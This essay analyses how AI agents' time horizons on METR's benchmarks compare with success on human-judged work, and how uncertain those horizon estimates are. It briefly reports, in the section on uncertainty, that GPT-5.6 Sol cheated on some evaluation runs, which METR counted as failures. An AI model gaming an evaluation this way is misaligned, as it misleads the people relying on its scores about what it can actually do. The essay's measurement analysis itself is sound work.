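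Researchers could measure transfer directly by comparing the same model before and after a round of training on scorable tasks, using both a benchmark and work that people judge. If the benchmark horizon doubled twice and the horizon on the judged work doubled once, half of the gain, measured in doublings, would have carried over. Comparisons between released models can't isolate this effect, because successive models also differ in size, data and other training. AI companies are in the best position to run the test because they have the intermediate versions of their models.

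## How agents do on work that people assign and judge

In most jobs, a person, rather than a hidden program, assigns the work and then accepts the result or sends it back. Researchers have studied agents under these conditions in open-source software, paid freelance projects and the daily work of AI companies. All three are closer to target work than METR's suite is, but each has its own selection effects.

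### Automatic tests and human review

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied automatic tests and human review to the same code. It used 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, 15 from stdlib-js and three from hypothesis. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original developer's tests. It passed them in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points).

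METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's solutions and found none that the project could merge, or add to its shared code, without substantial extra work.

| Problem | Share of the 11 solutions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Major parts lack tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below the project's standard | 89% | 75% |
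| Formatting or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

The problems outside the core function were about as common in solutions that passed the tests as in those that failed. Four passing solutions are too few for a firm conclusion, but METR seems to have learned little from the tests about the other qualities a maintainer cares about.

The agent's 38% success rate is close to what its horizon on METR's suite would predict. A model with a 59-minute horizon should succeed at roughly 45% of tasks that take 1.3 hours, and the gap between the two rates is well within the margin of error. So these real issues were not clearly harder than METR's own tasks when scored automatically, and the big drop came from changing the scoring.

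A rejected solution can still save time, which a pass-or-fail score doesn't measure. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time the whole job had taken the maintainers. The estimates were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software.

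In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 solutions that five models had written for 95 issues. METR mixed in 47 human solutions that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% therefore counts as 50%.

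Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average under human review, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers' main reasons for rejecting code were that it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, broke something else, or did not fix the issue.

Models failed for different reasons. Claude Opus 4's work was accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its failures were only about code quality, whereas the earlier model had failed the tests. A model's work can therefore get much closer to acceptable with little change in its acceptance rate. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models.

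METR also fitted a success curve to each set of judgments.

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

METR estimates a roughly sevenfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gaps in the other rows range from about twofold to about twentyfold, partly because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths and several of these horizons require extending the curve beyond the data.

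The study provides much weaker evidence about the slope. Scores under human review rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it reversed. The confidence interval for the difference in doubling time runs from 158 months longer under human review to 2 months shorter. METR describes only the difference in level as robust.

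Automatic tests can also be too harsh. In an analysis of coding benchmarks, OpenAI warns that tests taken from real projects are often written to check one specific change, so they can reject other valid solutions. METR looked for this error in a small sample and found it in one of 27 issues, far too rarely to offset the maintainers' rejections.

The models had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their code after a review. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. However, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests that they would normally require. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the sevenfold gap may not apply to current agents.

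### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* from projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Each of its 240 projects includes the client's brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the work they delivered. The projects include product design, animation, architecture, audio production and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

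The researchers started from the job categories on the freelance site Upwork and collected past projects from freelancers. They left out work that needs a physical presence, contact with the client along the way, or a long wait before anyone can judge the result. The index does not require automatic scoring, but it keeps several of METR's other filters. Fixing the double charges in the billing system would not qualify, because the engineer had to talk to the finance department and keep watch for two months.

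The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to this standard in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

That is a 27-fold rise in the odds of success in about a year. If success falls with project length as steeply as it does on average in METR's suite, where each doubling of length divides the odds by about 1.8, the rise equals five and a half doublings of the horizon, or one every 2.3 months. If the true slope is twice as steep, the horizon doubled every four and a half months. Under either assumption, progress may not be much slower when people judge the work.

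But this rise may slow. Many early failures had basic causes, such as corrupted files or missing parts, and fixing one of these weaknesses can make many projects feasible at once. A single model also accounts for much of the increase. Under the same assumption about the slope, moving from 21% to 41.3% accounts for about 1.6 of the five and a half doublings.

The time horizon on these projects is still well below the one on METR's tasks. If every project had the median length of 11.5 hours, GPT-6 Astra's 21% success rate would imply a horizon of about two and a half hours. Its reported horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, or 16 times as long. This estimate is crude because it uses one length for all the projects, and the freelancers are specialists who may work faster than METR's baseliners.

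### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

Unlike the freelance projects, a fixed collection that an outside team assembled, company records cover tasks that come up in the course of a job. In November 2026, OpenAI published success rates for tasks that its researchers hand to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports how often agents finished tasks without anyone stepping in.

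| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI described how it measures success in a September post covering January to July, and it may have changed the method since. Three steps in that method affect what the success rates mean.

An "agentic classifier", an AI system that can investigate a session as an agent would, judges whether each task succeeded. Its mistakes would matter most where agents do best. If it misjudged one in ten successes and one in ten failures, an agent that succeeds at 85% of short tasks would appear to succeed at 78%, and its 80% time horizon would appear shorter than it is. A true rate of 46% would hardly change. The classifier may also judge success by a different standard than a colleague would. Some of the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticized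 the agents' research judgment.

The human times are also estimates. OpenAI describes them as the time "a human" would take, but doesn't say whether that person already knows the project. If the estimates assume someone who does, a three-hour task might take a newcomer two days or more, based on METR's comparison of contractors with maintainers.

Finally, OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not establish. If 30 of every 100 tasks are uncertain and agents succeed at 46% of the other 70, the success rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. The omitted tasks are probably not a random sample, because whether a program now runs is easier to establish than whether an analysis was sound. Leaving them out therefore partly restores the selection for automatically scorable tasks that using company records seemed to avoid.

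Unassisted success is also a demanding standard. In the six months before the September post, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks. Counting those tasks as successes would have more than doubled the success rate for tasks of that length. An employer may be happy with an agent that needs one correction in a day's work, but anyone forecasting fully automated research has to use the lower figure.

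### From success rates to horizons

The logistic success curve turns these rates into rough horizons. The calculation uses one point for each group of tasks, placed at the geometric midpoint of its range: 170 minutes for the shorter group and 339 minutes for the longer. In natural logarithms, the odds formula from earlier reads

log(p/(1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

In March, the left-hand side is −1.21 for the shorter tasks and −1.90 for the longer ones, a difference of 0.69. The longer tasks are twice as long, and the natural logarithm of 2 is also 0.69, so the slope β is 1.0. The horizon is then 170 × e^(−1.21), or about 51 minutes.

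In October, the two values are −0.16 and −0.62. The slope is 0.46/0.69, or 0.66, and the horizon is 170 × e^(−0.16/0.66) minutes, or about 2.2 hours.

| Rough two-point estimate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The two horizons grew at such different rates because the curve became flatter. Agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones. A flatter curve extends further toward short tasks before it reaches 80%.

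The 80% figures are much less reliable than the 50% figures. The line is drawn through only two points, which leaves no data to check whether it fits, and both points come from tasks of two hours or more. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes. At 38%, it would be between 6 and 7 minutes. The same changes would move the 50% horizon only between 2.3 and 2.0 hours. Data on shorter tasks would improve the estimate of the 80% horizon far more than additional sessions in these two groups.

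At 50% success, a benchmark horizon of one working week is about 18 times the 2.2 hours, which is the gap factor. The two doubling times, about 5 months and 3.6 months, imply that the gap was doubling roughly once a year, close to the growing-gap example used earlier. But over seven months the gap would grow by only about half a doubling, and a modest error in the success rates or a change in the mix of tasks could produce a difference of that size.

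### Naam's comparison

Naam uses company data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly overstate what agents can do. The data come from OpenAI's November report and the model card (a technical summary) for Google's Gemini 4. For METR-style horizons of the same models, Naam uses estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. At 80% success, these estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI quickly becomes superhuman, implied horizons more than 110 times either company's.

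Naam also compares the internal horizons at OpenAI and Google with the horizon of the best model from any company on 1 September 2026. The ECI method gives that model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 13 to 16 minutes from the two-point calculation.

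The larger ratios partly reflect differences between the models being compared. A ratio of 133 is about seven doublings, and a ratio of 33 is about five. If Naam used the same OpenAI estimate in both comparisons, two of the seven doublings come from comparing OpenAI's internal work with a stronger model than the ones its staff were using. The 33-fold and 41-fold figures are the relevant ones for the effect of task selection.

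In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the ECI may be a poor basis for the comparison. Reported results from TH2, METR's newest suite, provide a way to test this. In METR's data, 50% horizons are typically four to ten times as long as 80% horizons, so the September estimate of a 26.7-hour 80% horizon implies a 50% horizon of about three to seven working weeks. That looks too high, because the figure reported for frontier models in November was about one week. The estimates for matching models fit the reported figure better. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours and a 50% horizon of roughly 26 to 66 hours, which includes one working week. The objection therefore counts against the 133-fold and 177-fold figures much more than against the 33-fold one.

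The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Some tasks that people delegate can't succeed, perhaps because the idea behind an experiment is wrong or the agent has no access to a system it needs. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but a company's records contain them. If only a share s of tasks is possible, the earlier formula for mixed work becomes, at 80% success,

t = h(s/0.8 − 1)^(1/β)

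With a slope β of 0.6, making 10% of tasks impossible cuts the 80% horizon to less than a third. Making 15% impossible cuts it to a tenth, but cuts the 50% horizon by less than half. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain much of a 33-fold gap at 80% success.

Naam generally argues that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks and leave out messier real work. On that view, impossible assignments should count, since employers have to deal with them too. Counting them is reasonable when estimating how much work will get done. But a comparison between agents and people should also count human failures, as METR did when it found that maintainers accepted only 68% of human solutions. If OpenAI's researchers would also fail at 15% of the tasks they delegate, the agents' low 80% horizon partly reflects how often research tasks fail, whoever does them.

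Impossible tasks also complicate Naam's claim that the gap is growing, because the four published success rates also fit a constant gap if 38% of OpenAI's delegated tasks of every length were bound to fail. Under that assumption, curves with the same slope fit both March and October. The horizon on the other 62% of tasks would have risen from 1.8 to 7.1 hours, doubling every 3.5 months, about as fast as METR's benchmark trend. Success rates on very short tasks could distinguish a constant gap from a growing one, because under this assumption they would never exceed 62%. Naam's 12-minute horizon at 80% success is evidence against a 62% ceiling if it was measured on short tasks that agents attempted, rather than extrapolated from a curve.

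The third objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic has not released comparably detailed data, and calls on it to do so. The measures Anthropic has published can't replace that data. According to The Rundown AI, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" work when it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself produced some of the ratings. METR examined Anthropic's progress from inside and found that scores on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative.

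Under the assumptions used above, Claude Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the Remote Labor Index corresponds to about a threefold difference in horizon. That difference would matter for forecasts but would not by itself close a 33-fold gap. It also would not close the gap at OpenAI and Google, where Naam compares each company's work with estimates for its own models.

Differences in how human times were estimated could also explain part of the gap. If OpenAI's estimates describe people who know the project, they are on a different scale from METR's. Applying the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers would reduce the 33-fold gap to between about twofold and sevenfold. That ratio may not hold at OpenAI, but differences in human times and impossible tasks could together account for the whole gap at 80% success. Forecasters would then have less reason to think that the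 benchmark itself was 33 times too optimistic, although agents would still fail at the company's work as often as before.

### How people choose what to delegate

Benchmark developers pick tasks they can package and score, while researchers delegate tasks they expect an agent to manage. Company success rates therefore cover tasks on which agents are more likely to succeed than they would be across research as a whole. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning was only a minimal fraction of agents' output. If researchers had delegated every decision about which experiments to run, the success rates would probably have been lower. In this respect, the company data understate the gap between benchmarks and the full job.

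Delegating a task to an agent can be worthwhile even when the agent usually fails. Suppose a three-hour task takes 10 minutes to explain and 20 minutes to check. Delegating it takes half an hour each time and saves three hours when the agent succeeds, so it saves time on average if the chance of success is above one in six. At March's success rate of 23%, delegating such tasks was already worthwhile.

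As agents improve, harder tasks pass that threshold, which can hide progress. For example, half of a team's three-hour tasks might be routine and half hard. In March, agents can do 40% of the routine tasks and 4% of the hard ones, so the team delegates only the routine ones and records a 40% success rate. By October, agents can do 70% of the routine tasks and 22% of the hard ones, so the team delegates both kinds and records 46%. The recorded rate rises by six percentage points, while the success rate across all the team's three-hour tasks rises by 24, from 22% to 46%.

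A separate OpenAI study of its coding agent Codex found that users moved from short exchanges toward longer and more difficult tasks as the agent improved. By May 2026, more than 70% of users had asked it for something that would take a person over an hour. Grouping tasks by estimated human time keeps the shift toward longer tasks from affecting OpenAI's success rates, but the three-hour tasks people assign can still become harder for agents in other ways.

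Users also learn what agents are good at and assign them more of it, which can make progress look faster than it is. Monitoring training runs was among the uses that grew notably at OpenAI between January and August. Udinmwen reports success rates for such checks and for inference coding. At those rates, if a group of tasks went from all inference coding to 39% checks, its overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% even if the agents did not improve. OpenAI acknowledges that its task mix changed, so better delegation may explain part of the rise from 23% to 46%.

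If analysts had success rates for each type of task, they could weight October's rates by March's mix of tasks to remove the effect of changes in the mix. Researchers could still be choosing harder or easier tasks within each type. To remove that effect too, a company would have to draw tasks at random from its project plans before anyone decided which ones to delegate, and give agents every task drawn.

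## How uncertain one model's horizon is

The comparisons with company records used each model's benchmark horizon as if it were known exactly, but the error bars are wide. In December 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of the interval is 11 times the bottom, a difference of three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa admits he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

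Even this interval accounts only for chance variation in which tasks METR included and how each attempt went. The calculation treats the human completion times as exact and the logistic curve as correct, and errors in either can change the estimated horizon substantially.

### Which tasks are in the suite

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular data by redrawing those data at random. METR's version is hierarchical, so it draws task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It draws with replacement, so one family may come up three times and another not at all. Each redraw of TH1.1's 79 families has about a 37% chance of missing any given one. After each redraw, the program recalculates the weights, fits a new success curve and records the horizon. After many redraws, the interval is the range covered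 by the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

Tasks in a family resemble each other, so an agent that can solve one of them can often solve the rest. This makes a family of 20 tasks much weaker evidence than 20 unrelated tasks. Drawing tasks one by one instead of in whole families would therefore give an interval that is too narrow.

In its March 2026 analysis, METR names the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in a model's horizon, often a factor of two in each direction. The roughly 230 tasks range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so there are few at any given length. They also differ in topic and messiness, and a model's result depends heavily on which topics happen to be common at each length.

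The problem gets worse as a suite saturates. To find the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that, including many that the model fails. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours when METR tested Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably. It never solved the other five, and those failures account for much of the drop in the fitted success curve at long task lengths.

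If each of the five hard tasks were its own family, a redraw would contain two or fewer copies of them in total about 12% of the time. With so few failures, the fitted curve would fall very slowly and cross 50% at a much longer task length. In other redraws, the hard tasks come up several times and the curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The shift is smaller in this direction because the model solves many shorter tasks, which keeps the curve high at those lengths. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

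| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (cheating counted as failure) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | 8 |

The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it comes from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from data. Excluding the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated also removed several informative long tasks, and the top of its interval rose to 11,400 hours.

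TH2 should help with this because it has longer tasks, some of which the strongest models should fail. The working-week horizon that Faisal reports for GPT-6 Astra is longer than any task in TH1.1. But most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, and a bootstrap over tasks doesn't account for errors in them. A newer model's interval could therefore be narrower than an older one's even if its horizon is no better known.

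### How long the tasks take people

Each task's length is an average of baselines or, where METR has no usable baselines, a guess by a researcher or outside expert. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks in TH1.1, or about 66, have lengths that were guessed.

METR measured how noisy both baselines and guesses of task length are. For baselines, it used tasks that several people had completed and assumed that each person's time was the task's true length multiplied by a random factor. About 80% of single baselines were within a factor of roughly three of the true length. For guesses, it used tasks whose length a researcher had estimated before anyone completed a baseline. About 80% of these guesses were within a factor of four of the true length.

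On a natural-logarithm scale, the error in a task's measured length has a standard deviation of 0.78 for a baseline and 1.05 for a guess. Averaging across people divides this error by the square root of their number. With two successful baselines, 80% of measured lengths should be within a factor of about 2 of the true length, and with four, within a factor of about 1.65. A guess is about as informative as half a baseline.

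Guesses this noisy will sometimes put tasks in the wrong order. If one task takes twice as long as another and the errors in the two guesses are independent, the guesses will be in the wrong order about a third of the time. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from METR's data, which list 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's task and 10 hours for the hard version.

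Overestimates and underestimates of task length don't cancel out for the strongest models, because the longest tasks on a noisy list are disproportionately ones whose lengths someone overestimated. Suppose 20 tasks each take eight hours, but METR has only guesses of their lengths. About two will be listed above 30 hours, and about two will be listed at two hours or less. A model that succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks will also succeed at about half of those listed above 30 hours, which makes its horizon look longer than it is. It will also fail about half of those listed at two hours or less, which makes it look less reliable on short tasks.

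Both effects flatten the success curve, which raises some models' horizons and lowers others. Suppose the data firmly establish that a strong model succeeds at 70% of two-hour tasks. If the slope β is 0.6, the curve through that point gives a 50% horizon of 8.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 49 minutes. If noise flattens the slope to 0.5, the 50% horizon rises to 10.9 hours and the 80% horizon falls to 41 minutes. For a weak model that succeeds at 30% of two-hour tasks, the same flattening lowers the 50% horizon from 29 minutes to 22.

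METR tried two ways of estimating the size of the effect. The simpler was to cap every task length at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15% and had less effect on older models and on 80% horizons. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that the high figures don't come from wildly overestimating the lengths of a few long tasks. That is reasonable, but any horizon above eight hours is an extrapolation when no task is listed as longer than that.

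The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), runs the problem backward. Nobody can remove the noise from the human times, but anyone can add more and see what happens. METR multiplied the task lengths by additional random factors, with more noise for guesses than for tasks with several baselines. It did this 200 times at each level of added noise and refitted the horizons each time. It then fitted a curve to the results:

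horizon with added noise = observed horizon × e^(cλ)

Here λ is the added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, and c measures how strongly the horizon responds to it. Setting λ to −1 gives an estimate of the horizon without noise, which is the observed horizon times e^(−c).

This correction lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, a 36% drop, which corresponds to a c of about 0.45. It raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. It barely changes the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, as expected if the problem affects only models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

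The size of the correction is very uncertain, though its direction is much better supported. The correction extends a trend from the range where METR added noise into a range where it has no data. In individual simulations, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR judges that correcting for noise might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but that anything from no reduction to 60% is possible.

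### Failed attempts and shared errors

SIMEX assumes that the errors in the task lengths are random and average out, but the lengths may also be too long or too short on average. In a reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler examined both kinds of error by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through to the models' horizons.

Including the uncertainty in human times made the confidence intervals 14% wider. If the widening applies on a logarithmic scale, an error of a factor of 2 in each direction becomes a factor of 2.2. The human times contribute an error about 55% as large as the existing one, but this widens the interval by only 14% because independent errors combine through their squares. So for a typical model, random errors in human times matter less than the choice of tasks, which agrees with METR's own ranking.

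Counting failed human attempts had a larger effect, raising horizons by 28 to 47%. METR's average includes only people who succeeded, which removes many of those who would have taken longest. The HCAST contributor compares two hypothetical tasks, one that takes people 1 to 10 hours and another that takes 1 to 100, with every time in each range equally likely. METR paid for attempts of up to eight hours, so the successful times for both tasks would fall between 1 and 8 hours, and both would get a measured length of about 4 hours. The geometric mean over everyone would be 4.8 hours for the first task and about 39 hours for the second, which only 7% of people would finish within the limit.

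Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, can use the failed attempts. It would treat an attempt that ended without success after eight hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. In the January 2026 note for METR, Kwa agrees that this would increase the measured lengths. The team left failures out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. If someone gave up after an hour because they misread an instruction, that hour is weak evidence of how long the task takes. The right correction is therefore probably smaller than one that counts every failure as evidence of a longer task.

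ErnestScribbler's correction and METR's noise correction move horizons in opposite directions because they address different faults. METR's removes random scatter, which exaggerates the longest task lengths and so inflates the strongest models' horizons. Leaving out failures makes task lengths too short on average, so ErnestScribbler's correction, which puts them back, raises horizons. Both faults can be present at once. If the two corrections were independent and both applied in full to Opus 4.6, its horizon would be between about 9.8 and 11.2 hours, not far below the published 12. For an older model with a horizon near the middle of the suite's task lengths, only the upward correction would have much effect.

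Averaging over more tasks does not reduce an error shared by all the human times. If every task took 2.3 times as long as METR believes, every horizon would also be 2.3 times as long, because the success curve depends only on the ratio of horizon to task length. The factor of 2.3 is ErnestScribbler's figure for the usual spread between people, and METR's standard deviation of 0.78 gives a similar factor of about 2.2. A shared error of 2.3 times in either direction would put the true horizon of a model measured at 12 hours anywhere between about 5 and 28 hours.

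Such an error depends partly on how task length is defined. Kwa notes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than METR's baseliners, so a suite timed on them would give shorter horizons for the same models. Using an ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would make measured task lengths about 25% longer. Kwa defends the choices as reasonable and says consistency mattered most, which is enough for comparing models with each other.

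Even careful measurement may not settle how long a task of several weeks is. Cotra points out that debugging one failing test is very hard to split among several people, whereas a month of software work divides fairly easily, and people often finish it fastest by working in parallel. A colleague at METR has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that takes one person four weeks might take a well-organized team one week, so the two conventions would give it quite different lengths. Cotra also guesses that splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people to work on the parts without knowing the whole might itself take two months.

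### The shape of the curve

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope β of 1, it predicts 99.9% success on one-minute tasks. Real models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial for them, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. One failure at a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds the same penalty as ten failures at a predicted 50%.

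The fitting procedure avoids this penalty by producing a flatter curve. With a slope of 0.6, the same model's predicted success on one-minute tasks is 98%, which allows for an occasional failure. But the slope applies to the whole curve, so failures on one-minute tasks also change the prediction for 20-hour tasks. The suite has too few tasks near that length to offset this effect.

METR tested how much this matters by rescoring every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this only improved Opus 4.6's results, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Those figures correspond to a slope that rose from about 0.6 to above 0.9. Only Opus 4.6's horizon dropped substantially, probably because it was the model closest to the end of the suite.

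METR also fitted eleven alternatives to its usual logistic curve. Several kept the logistic form but changed one assumption. One used the same slope for every model, and another capped success at 99.5% because people also make mistakes on trivial tasks. Others replaced the logistic curve with one that approaches 100% more slowly, or gave less weight to surprising failures. Four smoothed the observed success rates directly, without assuming a formula.

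Estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and about 2 at 80%. Compared with the standard fit, reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Most other models' horizons changed less, and the estimates generally stayed within the published intervals. Dropping the family weights or leaving out the very short SWAA tasks each changed horizons by less than 10%.

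To compare the curves, METR used cross-validation, which tests a curve on data left out of the fit. For each model, it fitted the curve to all but one task family, predicted the results on the omitted family, and repeated this for every family. Leaving out single tasks would have made the test too easy, because the fit would still have included similar tasks from the same family.

The logistic curve with a shared slope predicted best on both of METR's error measures, though several alternatives, including the original, did about as well. The shared slope also beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures in Nguyen and Fithian's own cross-validation. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise than information.

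| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon as fitted | After the noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 h | 7.6 h |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 h | 7.1 h |
| Weibull (borrowed from survival analysis) | 11.2 h | 6.8 h |
| Logistic with a shared slope | 8.4 h | 7.9 h |

The curve with the best predictions puts Opus 4.6 at about 8.4 hours, 30% below the headline figure. It also hardly needs the noise correction, since noise can't flatten one model's slope separately from the others. After the correction, all four curves agree to within about an hour, which makes the choice of curve look less important. But all four corrected figures rely on the same estimate of the noise, so an error in that estimate would make them all wrong.

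A shared slope gives every model the same ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons, about one to five in this fit. If a company made its next model much more reliable on short tasks without improving it on long ones, a fit with a shared slope would not show the change.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. If a model succeeds 80% of the time on a typical task, its success rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher on an easier task but up to 80 points lower on a harder one, so its average across all tasks is below 80%.

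The reasoning is sound for a curve that describes typical tasks, but METR fits its curve to attempts at tasks of every difficulty, so the hard ones already lower it. The smoothing methods provide a check because they follow the average success rate without assuming a formula. One of them puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 67 minutes before the noise correction, compared with about 70 for the standard curve. If the standard curve overstated the horizon tenfold, the two estimates should have differed widely. For tasks like those in the suite, METR's alternatives suggest that the published 80% horizons are, if anything, somewhat low.

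Until March 2026, METR's estimates also contained a mistake. Its fitting program used regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme parameter values. The penalty grew with the square of the slope, so every curve came out slightly too flat. As in the example of the strong and weak models, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and lowered every model's 80% horizon. When METR removed the effect on 3 March, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, or a little over a month of progress at a four-month doubling time. The mistake was small compared with the intervals, but it made the newest models look better relative to the oldest ones.

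The shared slope, the noise correction and the test on tasks under 15 minutes all lower the estimated horizons of the strongest models, and leaving out the public tasks lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6. Only the treatment of failed baselines clearly raises horizons. The best guess for the true horizon of Opus 4.6 on tasks like METR's is therefore probably somewhat below 12 hours. This guess does not account for the gap between the model's horizon on those tasks and on other work.

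### Reading a single horizon

A single horizon estimate gives a rough order of magnitude. The interval for Opus 4.5 excludes both ten minutes and a month, so METR's estimate distinguishes that model from GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes. But an employer couldn't determine from it whether the model would succeed at half of all three-hour tasks or half of all ten-hour tasks, even if the employer's work were exactly like METR's tasks.

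Comparing two models is somewhat easier, because METR gives them the same tasks and much of the error cancels in the ratio of their horizons. The published intervals don't reflect this, since METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so two models can differ clearly even if their intervals overlap heavily. To test whether they do, METR would have to use the same redrawn tasks for both models and record the ratio of their horizons for each redraw.

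The errors only partly cancel when two models are compared. Suppose the 95% confidence interval for each model's horizon extends a factor of 2 in each direction, and the two errors have a correlation of 0.5. The ratio of the horizons is then also uncertain by a factor of 2. With a correlation of 0.8, that falls to a factor of about 1.55, so one model would still have to be about 55% ahead before its lead was clear. Kwa says the error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller" and sees little point in caring whether a new model is just below the frontier, 10% above the previous best or 20% above it.

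News reports of a new record on METR's chart are often about a lead of that size. A 20% lead is about a quarter of a doubling, or one month of progress at a four-month doubling time. The 6% difference between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule for cheating is no evidence that either model is stronger.

Results on individual tasks can be more informative than the horizon, and they don't depend on the shape of a fitted curve. Cotra gives weight to the 14 long tasks that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, but doesn't take its 12-hour horizon literally. A reader who knows what kind of program a model has built, and how often it succeeded, can judge whether a planned job is similar.

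Horizons at higher success rates are harder to estimate. Kwa warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement, because the logistic curve has only two parameters, which are fitted to all the data at once. If a model improves on tasks it solves only 20% of the time, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the model hasn't got worse at any task. Kwa would prefer a more flexible curve for measuring high success rates, provided there are enough tasks to fit it.

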